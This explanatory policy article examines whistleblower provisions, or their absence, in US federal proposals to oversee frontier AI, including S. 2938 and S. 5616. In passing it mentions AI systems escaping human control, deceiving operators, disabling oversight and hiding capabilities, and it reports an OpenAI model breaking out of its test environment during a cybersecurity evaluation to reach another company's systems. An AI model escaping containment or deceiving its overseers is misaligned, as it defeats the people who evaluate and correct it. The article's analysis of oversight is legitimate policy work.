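# Whistleblower provisions in federal proposals to oversee frontier AI

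## What whistleblower protection and AI oversight each do

Whistleblower protection is a branch of employment law that limits what an employer may do to a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger inside the organisation. AI oversight requires the companies that build AI models to test, disclose or ask permission, and a public office enforces these duties. Since 2023, members of the US Congress have proposed several oversight regimes for frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models (bills usually set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations). Some of these proposals include a whistleblower provision, a clause for protecting, receiving or rewarding reports by insiders, but several of the best known do not. A separate bill, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect insiders without creating a regulator.

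LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, treats whistleblower law as a way for government to gather information. On that view, whistleblower law overlaps with oversight, because oversight tools also exist largely to give officials information that a company already has. Congress could therefore pass whistleblower protection as a separate law or make it one of a regulator's powers. Which option works better depends on details that the general term "protection" tends to leave out.

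### The parts of a whistleblower provision

A whistleblower provision has to define whom it covers, and the narrowest laws cover only employees. *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards*, a checklist for congressional drafters from the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, adds former employees, job applicants and volunteers. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), a guide by Ganz and Koch, who advocate such laws, would also cover board members and the outside firms that test models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Gantt points out in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* that it is unclear who fits that description, and critics read it as excluding contractors, external auditors and staff whose work does not directly address those risks.

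The laws differ most over what a worker may report. Many protect only reports of legal violations, while others also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. That phrase appears in the Whistleblower Protection Act, the 1989 statute for federal civil servants, and decades of cases have made its meaning fairly definite. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) lists three factors that the tribunal for these cases weighs: how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and how bad the consequences would be. Likelihood and timing decide whether the danger is specific, and the consequences decide whether it is substantial. The worker can be wrong, as long as a disinterested observer with the same essential facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion. A mere disagreement over policy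 does not qualify.

A draft report by California's expert group on frontier AI seemed to favour another trigger for whistleblower protection, a breach of the company's own policies. LawAI objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. That seems right, because a company with no safety policy would have none to breach.

A report becomes a protected disclosure only if it also goes to a recipient that the law recognises. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of recipient: the employer, a government body, and the public. Workers often move outward through these levels. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), half of the whistleblowers first reported outside their organisation, and over 80% did so by their last report. A clause that protects only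 reports to government would not cover the first reports of the half who started internally. The US civil servants' statute covers disclosures to the news media, and a federal appeals court applied it to a former police chief who had spoken to the *Washington Post*. Ganz and Koch therefore overstate their case against protecting disclosure to the public when they say it has no precedent in the United States. Their caution is easier to defend for companies with trade secrets to guard.

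Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm done to a worker for making a report. Beri and Baker found it in 57–67% of their cases, but they sampled from lists of famous whistleblowers, so the rate may not hold for ordinary ones. Statutes mostly address harm at work. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* notes that they generally do not apply when an employer investigates the whistleblower or sues for defamation.

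The link between report and punishment is usually hard to prove, so the burden of proof matters much. Under the civil servants' statute, the worker must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. Evidence that the boss knew of the report and acted soon afterwards can be enough. The employer must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. Some other laws place a heavier burden on the worker.

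A worker who wins may get the job back, along with lost pay and legal fees. Filing deadlines range from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years for civil servants. Back pay is more complicated at AI companies because they pay so much in shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures in which equity makes up 44–57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic, so back pay that excluded equity would replace only about half of the loss.

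None of this obliges anyone to investigate the danger. An employee can keep the job and win the lawsuit without ever learning whether an official looked into the report. The civil servants' statute is unusual in attaching a duty to act. The Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency, has 45 days to decide whether a disclosure is probably well founded. If it is, the head of the agency concerned must investigate and report back within 60 days, unless the Special Counsel agrees to more time. European Union law requires an acknowledgement within 7 days and substantive feedback within three months. Such deadlines bear on whether people report at all. Beri and Baker found several common deterrents, each present in 40–80% of their cases, and one was distrust that anyone would act. They reserve the term "whistleblower programme" for a central office that receives and investigates tips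 and also offers protection or payment, so a ban on retaliation alone does not qualify.

### The tools of an oversight regime

An oversight body, the federal office that would supervise frontier developers, could hold some or all of these powers:

- Licensing requires a developer to get government permission before it trains or releases a model. In 2026 senior Trump administration officials considered a version modelled on drug approval, according to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*.
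- Evaluation before release means that government testers, or testers whom the government accepts, measure a model's dangerous capabilities before the public can use it.
- In an audit, an independent third party judges whether a company's safety practices are adequate and whether the company follows them.
- An incident report is a notice that a developer must send to government after a defined safety failure, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).
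- An emergency order restricts or withdraws a model at once. The nearest US example came on June 12, 2026, when the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public.

Most of these tools depend on information that the developer supplies. An auditor reads records the company produces, and an incident report exists only if someone at the company files it. Insiders can report what the developer leaves out. Ganz and Koch cite a finding that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits expose 16.5%. Fraud is a poor proxy for a badly run safety test, but the figures suggest why a regulator would want information from both whistleblowers and audits.

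Oversight laws also help whistleblowers because each duty they impose creates a potential violation that someone can report. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects reports about breaches of any federal, state or local law. If Congress required frontier developers to submit test results, the statute would protect a California employee who reported a breach, even if the federal law had no whistleblower clause, unless Congress also preempted the statute. Protection for an employee in another state would depend on that state's law.

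### Why AI employees are exposed

No general federal statute protects private-sector workers who report wrongdoing. Congress has legislated industry by industry, and in its 2012 report *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*, the Congressional Research Service counted at least 18 statutes with whistleblower provisions. Employees in the technology industry still have no statute of their own, so they have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may help staff at publicly traded AI companies, but only if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of securities rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. A lawyer might argue that a company that broke its public safety promises had misled investors. But Wilson and colleagues point out that employees of a company that made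 no promises would have no such claim, however dangerous its models.

State laws fill part of the gap, but their coverage varies. Some states protect only government workers, according to the National Whistleblower Center, and most of the others protect only reports of violations. Some are stricter still. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026) describes a Georgia case about severe understaffing that allegedly led to an attempted suicide. The court held that the state's whistleblower statute could not protect the worker because no Georgia law made understaffing a crime. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as the only state whose law goes beyond violations, but LawAI quotes an Illinois statute that also protects good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger."

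California law matters most because most frontier developers have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code strongly protects employees who report violations, but it does not protect those who report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 protects some reports of danger, but only if the employee reasonably believes that the danger results from a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, caused in one of a few listed ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

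As a last resort, workers can turn to the "public policy exception", a judge-made rule recognised in 44 states that can make a dismissal unlawful even where no statute applies. Wilson and colleagues report, however, that courts have required the worker to identify a specific statutory violation. A claim under the exception does sometimes succeed where a statutory claim fails. In an Ohio case that Ali recounts, two workers fell outside the state's whistleblower statute because what they reported was not a crime, but their public policy claim survived. Still, workers deciding whether to report need to know if they will be protected, and they cannot be sure in advance that the exception will apply.

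Contracts can also discourage employees from speaking up. In 2024 OpenAI made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and losing their vested equity, and it dropped the terms after press coverage. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a whistleblower, but few employees will want to test this themselves, so LawAI recommends a clause that prevents any agreement from waiving the protection.

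### Two senses of "bundled"

A whistleblower provision is "bundled", in the sense that matters for how protection works, when it sits inside a law that also creates a regulator or safety duties. For example, the Great American AI Act, a 2026 House discussion draft (text released for comment before formal introduction), would protect some whistleblowers and also put a Commerce Department centre in charge of audits.

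The other sense concerns only how a bill gets through Congress. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Chris Coons offered protections nearly identical to those in Grassley's bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The amendment would be part of a bill with hundreds of pages of military policy, but it would create no AI regulator. If it passed, AI employees would have, in substance, a standalone law. Conversely, a short bill that moves through Congress by itself can create a licensing office and protect the office's informants. Arguments about legislative tactics therefore do little to settle whether a regulator should run the reporting channel (the office or procedure that receives insiders' reports).

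### Two test cases

In the withheld-test case, a law requires a frontier developer to send the result of a safety test to the government. The developer gets a bad result and does not send it, and an employee knows this.

A clause that protects only reports of legal violations is enough in this case. The employee can point to a duty and a missing document, and the office that required the result is the obvious place to report it, because that office knows what it should have received and can demand it. Without the testing requirement, though, the same employee with the same alarming result would have no violation to report.

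In the remaining case, lawful danger, an employee believes that a model is dangerous although nobody has broken a rule. In LawAI's example, a company releases a model even though internal tests show that, after a little manipulation, it gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar real incident, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They consider it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body beforehand.

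This employee needs a law that protects reports of danger. The bioweapon report would probably satisfy the three factors in the civil servants' statute, since the tests are evidence of how likely the harm is, the release sets when it could happen, and the potential harm is enormous. A general fear about where AI is heading probably would not. In California, SB 53 might cover the same report if the employee worked on safety risks. It probably would not if the report concerned conventional explosives, another of LawAI's examples, instead of a biological weapon.

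Companies can object that a danger standard invites employees to leak secrets whenever they dislike a product launch. The exclusion for policy disagreements partly answers this objection, and LawAI suggests addressing concerns about trade secrets by protecting only reports made to a designated government office. That office would need staff who can read and judge a safety evaluation, which takes more expertise than noticing that a required document never arrived.

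Trade secret law also treats the two employees differently. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protects the employee who reports the withheld test but not the one who reports a lawful danger. If a new clause only banned retaliation, the second employee could keep their job but still be sued by the company for disclosing the test data.

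The government's options also depend on whether the developer broke the law. An oversight body could impose the penalty set by statute on a developer that hid a required result. If the release was lawful, the body would have no violation to punish, and it could stop the model only if Congress had also given it the power to license models or issue emergency orders.

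## The Blumenthal–Hawley proposals: the 2023 licensing framework and the 2025 evaluation bill

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, have made two of the best-known proposals for federal AI oversight. In September 2023 they published an outline of a licensing regime, and in September 2025 they introduced a narrower bill that would require developers to take part in government testing. Neither contains a whistleblower provision, although former AI company insiders told the senators' subcommittee in 2024 why they wanted one. The 2025 bill would still protect some whistleblowers, largely by accident, because it creates legal duties and some state laws protect employees who report violations of such duties.

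### The 2023 framework

The framework from Senator Blumenthal's office is a short list of principles, not legislative text. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents. The body could audit companies that seek licences. Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules as well, and people could sue a company whose models had harmed them. A public database would provide information about models and significant incidents.

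The framework does not mention whistleblowers, retaliation or a reporting channel for employees. It refers to workers mainly where it directs the proposed oversight body to monitor AI's effects on employment. It does more for independent researchers, requiring developers to give them the data they need to evaluate a model.

Reports from insiders would have been useful almost everywhere in this scheme. Registration depends on whether a model counts as sophisticated, and the framework sets no computing threshold. A company could decide that a new model isn't sophisticated enough and never register it, and the staff who built it would be best placed to contradict the company.

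The licence conditions also leave room for a company to have a testing programme on paper but skip the tests before a rushed launch. At the subcommittee's 2024 hearing, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a safety board that it shared with OpenAI (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). On her account, Microsoft bypassed an internal process but did not necessarily break a law. If a licence had obliged the company to follow its own risk management programme, an employee could have reported the launch as a breach. LawAI's objection to protecting reports about company policies would also lose some force, because a licensed developer could choose a weak policy but could not choose to have none.

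An employee who had witnessed a serious failure could search the public incident database to see whether the company had reported it. Audits would cover "companies seeking licenses", which, read literally, excludes companies that already have one. The oversight body might therefore hear of a lapse between applications only from staff. Even during an audit, a tip could help the auditors choose which records to request.

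Employees could also have reported to state attorneys general, but those reports would have been protected only if some law recognised attorneys general as recipients. The private lawsuits would not have helped a dismissed employee, because the framework reserves them for people harmed by a company's models and systems, and an employee fired for making a report is harmed by the employer. At most, the employee could have been a witness in someone else's case.

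The omission of whistleblowers is not evidence of hostility toward them. At the hearing on September 12, 2023, Blumenthal said that the senators had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated the framework for comment. The framework also leaves out other basics, such as the size of penalties. But it does include conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff and watermarks on deepfakes, so lack of space does not fully explain the omission.

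### What the witnesses asked for

One of the three witnesses at the 2023 hearing, Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog, raised whistleblower protection in writing. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Woodrow Hartzog*, Hartzog (2023) told Congress that it "must protect researchers and whistleblowers". For whistleblowers, Hartzog specifically proposed widening the exceptions to nondisclosure agreements, following the Silenced No More Acts in California and Washington, which limit employers' use of such agreements to hide harassment and discrimination. Such an exception protects the person who spoke from a lawsuit for breach of contract, but not from being fired. Hartzog also favoured licensing, suggested that a new federal agency could coordinate the rules, and put whistleblower protection among the "other structural rules" that would help. This suggests that Hartzog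 saw whistleblower protection more as a complement to a regulator than as a substitute for one.

The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), covers more than two hours on licensing, deepfakes, children's use of chatbots and business with China, but no senator or witness mentions whistleblowers aloud. Blumenthal told Hartzog that he had read the testimony, and later asked the panel whether licensing and an oversight body would be enough and what powers the body would need. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, replied that licensing was indispensable in high-risk cases but could not deal with everything, and that every agency would have to learn to assess AI. In that exchange, neither man discussed where the body would get information that a company withheld.

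In a news article the following week, *Experts Highlight Need for Whistleblower Protections in Senate Hearing on AI Regulation*, Reeves (2023) quoted Hartzog's written passage as if it were part of the spoken remarks. Reeves also went further than Hartzog, arguing that an AI agency should have its own whistleblower programme because regulators of securities, commodities and taxes have them. This is an early argument for a bundled provision, but Reeves was an interested party, as a clerk at a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

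The hearing of September 17, 2024, by contrast, was titled "Insiders' Perspectives", and all four witnesses had worked at a large AI company or sat on the board of one. William Saunders had resigned from OpenAI that February after three years as a researcher. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, asked for "a clear point of contact, and legal protections for whistleblowing employees" and endorsed the oversight body and transparency rules in the senators' framework. Saunders therefore wanted both a regulator and protection for the people who report to it.

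Saunders also said that, for long periods, security weaknesses at OpenAI would have let hundreds of engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. An insider might have wanted to report this danger, but Saunders did not suggest that it broke any law.

Blumenthal raised whistleblowing in the second round of questions and asked the witnesses to expand on it. Saunders recalled that OpenAI gave departing staff a non-disparagement agreement that also forbade them to tell anyone they had signed it. One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had about $1.7 million in equity at stake, according to OnLabor, a labour law blog. Saunders said employees did not know which part of the government had the expertise to understand a given problem and the ability to act on it. Saunders also argued that the law should protect employees when they suspect harm or risk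 to society, not only when they suspect a violation.

Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, tried to work out when reporting a problem would breach a nondisclosure agreement and found no help inside the industry. Mitchell wanted an agency that employees could call with hypothetical questions before deciding what to do, and suggested that companies might have to explain whistleblowing to new staff. A ban on retaliation would meet neither request. Answering employees' questions would require government staff who know both the law and the technology.

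Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, asked for clear legal channels for reporting safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover, and commended the senators' work on their framework. In the discussion, Toner attributed this gap to how little Congress has regulated the technology industry. Many worrying practices are therefore legal, and an employee has to guess whether a concern is enough of a financial matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Toner concluded that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". The argument also implies, though nobody at the hearing said so, that each new rule should expand what existing whistleblower laws cover.

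The fourth witness, David Evan Harris, had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta. He supported licensing, liability and labels for AI-generated content, but did not ask for whistleblower protection. He warned that industry lobbyists in California had persuaded legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may". This wording matters for whistleblowers because a company cannot violate a provision that says only what it may do, so an employee would have nothing to report under a law that covers violations.

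Saunders had attached to the written testimony the open letter in which OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees complained about the limits of ordinary whistleblower law. The letter addressed its demands to companies, not Congress, and asked them for an anonymous process through which staff could reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The signatories accepted that they should use such a process first, but wanted to remain free to go public until one existed. They also argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. On that reasoning, a strong regulator would make whistleblowers less essential, whereas the testimony implies that a regulator would need them.

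Blumenthal was sympathetic but made no commitment. He restated Toner's point that a company's failure to build safety features may be legal, so whistleblower law, read strictly, may not cover a report about it. He called this "a very important point", then asked whether companies reward employees for safety work. Earlier he had said that he and Hawley were open to ways of strengthening their framework and hoped to have bill text "very, very shortly". Hawley had thanked the witnesses for being willing to speak up, but did not join the exchange about whistleblower protections.

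### The 2025 evaluation bill

A year later the two senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which is much narrower than the framework. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Energy would have to set up a programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The tests would estimate how likely a system is to escape human control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or help an adversary build weapons.

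Each developer of such a system must take part in the programme. It must also give the Secretary of Energy, on request, whatever the programme needs, which may include the system's code, training data and weights and detailed information about its training. Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting both duties. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

The Department would give each participating developer a formal report on the risks it found and would develop recommended containment measures, but a developer that had cooperated fully could release its system regardless of the report's findings. The programme would mainly provide information to Congress. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent form of federal oversight, possibly including licensing. The programme would also have to develop options, up to and including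 nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill has no whistleblower clause, and it drops parts of the framework that insiders could have used. Developers would have no duty to report incidents, and there would be no public database that insiders could check for unreported ones. The bill defines an "adverse AI incident" in detail, and the definition covers a system that disables oversight or hides its true capabilities. But it uses the term only to specify what the Department should test for. If an employee saw a model do either of these things inside the company, the company would not have to report it to anyone.

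The required plan for permanent oversight has a similar gap. It must include proposals for automatic, continuous monitoring of AI hardware, but it need not cover reports from the people who run that hardware. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis from a research institute that warns about superintelligence, welcomed the bill and proposed improvements on international coordination and on the monitoring of training and internal use, but did not propose a whistleblower clause.

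MIRI's point about internal use also matters for potential whistleblowers. The bill defines "deploy" as giving someone outside the developer's custody access to a system, so a company could run a dangerous model internally without triggering the ban. MIRI objects that developers need not disclose anything before training or internal use. The bill requires no automatic disclosure at those stages, but its definition of a developer includes a company that has taken steps to start a training run, so the Secretary could arguably request information that early if the Secretary knew there was something to ask about. At the 2023 hearing, Smith had suggested that developers might have to notify an authority when a training run begins and ends. S. 2938 contains no such requirement. If it did, an employee could report a secret training run as a violation.

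### How a federal duty protects a report

Suppose an engineer in California learns that their company has left a bad test result out of its submission to the Department of Energy. Today no federal law requires the submission. If the Department had asked for the result, S. 2938 would make omitting it a violation of a federal statute, and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would then protect the engineer's report. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and may report to a government agency or to a superior at the company. The same section protects an employee who refuses to take part in a violation, such as deleting the result from the file when a manager tells them to.

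S. 2938 contains no preemption clause, so it would leave this state protection in place. Because of the new duty, the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act would also cover a confidential report to the Department.

The fine of at least $1 million a day makes an employee's report valuable. Suppose the Department sets a March 1 deadline for all of a developer's biological weapons tests, and the developer withholds one alarming result, then releases the model on April 1. If an employee tells the Department on June 9, the violation has lasted 100 days and the developer owes at least $100 million. If the employee had reported it on March 11, the minimum fine would have been $10 million, and the Department could still have warned the developer that a release would be illegal. From April 1 the developer is also violating the ban on deployment, and the bill leaves open whether a day with two violations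 counts twice.

Because the fine grows over time, an employee can argue internally early on that correcting the submission in the first week costs little compared with waiting. Once the company has hidden the result for months, an honest employee could expose it to a very large fine, so managers have a stronger motive to intimidate anyone who might talk. The size of the fine does not change the employee's own incentives, because the bill offers employees no share of it.

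The Department can demand the weights and run its own tests, so it may find a dangerous capability without seeing the company's result. This is an advantage over a regime that relies on paperwork, but tips from employees could still help. The Department would have to think of the right test, and an employee could tell it which one to run. Some violations would also be nearly invisible from outside, for example if the company supplied weights that were not those of the model it released. The bill gives the Department no express power to inspect a company's premises or question its staff.

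The employee's protection is less secure than this example suggests, because the bill requires developers to provide materials only "on request". Its list of materials does not name internal test results, though it is broad enough to include them. If the Department never asked for the result, the company can say that it withheld nothing, and an engineer may not know what the Department asked for. California's "reasonable cause" standard allows for honest mistakes, but a cautious employee might not want to rely on it. A rule that developers must submit every result of a certain kind would be easier for employees to use, because anyone who knew the rule could recognise a breach.

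Protection for an employee who reports a breach would also depend on location, because Congress would have left it to some fifty different state laws. The company would face the same fine everywhere, but the engineer would be unprotected in states with narrower statutes. Where a statute requires the reported conduct to be a crime, as in Ali's Ohio case, a court would have to decide whether this breach qualifies, because S. 2938 provides that a violator "shall be fined" without specifying whether the penalty is civil or criminal.

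State protection would also lapse when the programme ends, even if Congress repealed no whistleblower law. After seven years, there would be no programme for developers to take part in or give information to, so a developer that withheld a new result would no longer be violating the Act.

### Where the duty does not reach

In the lawful-danger case, the developer does everything S. 2938 requires, including handing over the weights, the code and all its test results. The Department confirms in its report that the model gives effective help with biological weapons, and the company releases it anyway. The company owes no fine because the release is legal, and section 1102.5 does not apply to an employee who objects because there is no violation to report. The employee is no better protected than before Congress acted, even though the government has documented the danger.

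The same is true of the security weaknesses that Saunders described. S. 2938 would let the Department obtain a copy of a model's weights, but it sets no standard for how the developer must protect the developer's own copy. Under the 2023 framework, poor security might have breached the condition on risk management, depending on how Congress wrote that condition. Models below the computing threshold fall outside the bill, even if an employee thinks they are dangerous. The Secretary can propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution.

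A broader duty would reduce the problem. If the law forbade developers to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, many reports of danger would also be reports of a violation, which state laws like California's would protect. But the duty would be vague, so companies would not know exactly what the law prohibits, and employees would have to judge whether a risk was unreasonable before knowing whether they could safely report it. A specific duty, like the one to hand over test results when asked, is easier to recognise but leaves more dangers outside the law.

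Grassley's standalone bill, by contrast, protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law. Hawley, but not Blumenthal, was an original co-sponsor of that bill in May 2025, four months before Hawley introduced S. 2938. He may have left employees out of S. 2938 because he thought Grassley's bill already covered them, but S. 2938 does not refer to that bill and would take effect without it.

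## The 2024 Senate framework on extreme risks and the bill that followed

In April 2024, between the two Blumenthal–Hawley proposals, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) published a plan to license frontier models on national security grounds. In December they turned it into a bill, with the Democrat Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor. Neither text contains a whistleblower provision, although the bill would have created an office that could block dangerous models and would have relied mostly on developers' own test results to judge them.

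### The April 2024 framework

The senators attached their framework to a 2024 letter to the Senate's AI working group. The framework would cover only models that were trained using more than 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Developers would have to guard against four "extreme risks": the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

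A developer would notify the oversight body before starting a training run, then build in safeguards and protect the model from theft. Before release, the model would have to pass an evaluation and the developer would need a licence. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, while a riskier one might be licensed only for use by vetted customers. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report big purchases and check who their customers were.

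The framework does not mention whistleblowers, retaliation or a reporting channel for employees. Several of its duties would still have given insiders violations to report. A secret training run, which would be legal under S. 2938, would have breached the framework. Hardware sellers' reports might have exposed some secret runs, but a developer that already owned enough chips could have started one without making a reportable purchase. The licence tiers would have created violations that account managers could recognise as easily as researchers could, such as giving an unvetted customer access to a restricted model.

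### Where an insider would have reported

The senators left open who would run the scheme. They listed the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, a new agency, and an interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The choice would affect whether the official who receives an insider's report may lawfully see the information in it and can act on it.

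Trade secrets pose little difficulty, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity for reports of suspected violations would apply whichever of the four options Congress chose. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, whom many whistleblower laws leave out. But it protects only against liability under trade secret law, so it would not help an employee who disclosed classified information.

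A company's own test results are not usually classified, but tests of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may rely on government secrets, and the later bill S. 2938 would provide for classified testing. Fewer employees would see a classified result, and those employees could lawfully show it only to someone with the right clearance and a reason to see it.

CFIUS, which reviews foreign investments for security risks, could meet the clearance requirement. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. CFIUS also accepts tips from the public, and says that staff read every tip and keep it confidential as far as the law permits. It also says that staff may share tips among member agencies, have no obligation to act on them and generally cannot tell senders what happened. The tips page does not mention protection from retaliation.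 People submit tips by email, which is not suitable for classified test results, so an insider would first have to ask for a secure way to send them.

If an AI oversight body copied CFIUS's secrecy, it would create a further problem. By law, CFIUS cannot publish what companies file, and it will not confirm that a filing exists. An engineer who suspected that their company had never submitted a test result would have no public record to check. The secrecy rule covers filings, and CFIUS does not treat tips as filings, so an informant may have weaker protection from disclosure than the company.

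The Commerce option would have drawn on two existing agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology develops tests and standards, and its staff could assess a technical warning. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls, and its staff have experience investigating companies. The framework did not specify which agency would receive employees' reports, and a report could easily stall between the two.

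The Department of Energy has the most experience with nuclear secrets and already has a programme for people who need to report classified information. Under the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*, they may report to members of the responsible congressional committees, committee staff with the right clearance, the department's inspector general, the FBI, or another office that the Secretary designates. The inspector general must advise them on disclosing the information securely and help protect their identity. If a contractor retaliates, the Secretary can order it to undo the harm, and can sue the contractor if it refuses.

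Most AI employees could not use this programme, because it covers only employees of the department and its contractors who work on the department's defence activities. Being regulated by Energy would not make a frontier developer a contractor. The information reported must also be evidence of a violation, gross mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority or a false statement to Congress, so evidence of danger alone would not qualify. Placing AI oversight in Energy would have let insiders take a classified report to officials who could lawfully read it, but Congress would still have had to extend the programme's protection to those insiders.

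A new agency would have started with no channel for whistleblower reports. Congress could have designed one for AI employees, but would also have had to arrange clearances, secure premises and a complaints procedure. The senators wanted the oversight body to combine AI scientists with specialists on loan from other agencies, wherever in government it was placed. That mix of staff would have partly answered Saunders's later complaint that employees did not know whom in government to tell.

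### What the bill kept and what it dropped

Romney did not expect quick results, saying in June that "we move as slow as molasses" (Roll Call, *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, 2024). The senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on December 19, about two weeks before that Congress ended. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists no action on the bill other than its introduction.

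The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. Eight other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration, would each have lent it staff for at least a year. The bill would have authorised $50 million for the Office. It also added radiological threats to the framework's four risks.

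The Office would design an evaluation to measure how much a model increases these risks compared with what a person could do without a frontier model. Every developer that wanted to deploy a covered model would have to run this evaluation, notify the under secretary in writing and send in the results. The under secretary could then open a review, which would have to end within 90 days of accepting the notice. The under secretary could prohibit deployment if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

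The bill dropped the framework's requirement to give notice before training, so a secret training run would no longer have been a violation in itself. It also replaced the licence with a power to object, which the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes as a "presumption of approval". The bill did not expressly require a developer to wait for a review to finish, although Commerce could have set timelines by regulation.

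Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. For other violations, the under secretary would impose a fine of up to $1 million a day, whereas S. 2938 sets that amount as the minimum.

The bill contains no whistleblower provision. Section 5 requires the Office to set up reporting procedures for developers, data centres, chip sellers and cloud providers, but not for their employees. It also requires procedures to protect proprietary or sensitive information, but these cover only information supplied under the bill's own reporting requirements, which would not include a voluntary tip. Sections 6 and 7 deal with technical advice and cybersecurity standards, section 8 lists the companies' duties, and section 9 sets the penalties, none of which is for retaliation.

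### Catching a false or missing report

In one respect, S. 5616 would have helped the employee in the withheld-test case more than S. 2938. It would have required developers to submit the results of the official evaluation without being asked. Because the bill did not preempt state law, section 1102.5 would have protected a California employee who reported a company's failure to submit them. If the company had altered the result, the employee might also have been protected in states that cover only reports of crimes, because knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a federal crime.

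An omission could be harder to judge. A company's model might fail the biological part of the evaluation, and the company might then adjust its safeguards, rerun the test and send only the second result. The bill requires "an evaluation" and its results, and the Office's regulations would have had to settle whether the company also had to report the failed run. The company would have had to send results from its other internal tests only if the under secretary asked for them during a review.

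Without a tip, the Office would have had trouble noticing either problem. It could see that a company had launched a model without sending a notice, but it could not tell from the launch whether training had passed 10^26 operations. Its register of data centres would have helped only a little, because owners had to report only sites capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A site just below that size could, at its theoretical maximum, reach the training threshold in about twelve days, so a covered model could have been trained at a data centre the Office did not know about.

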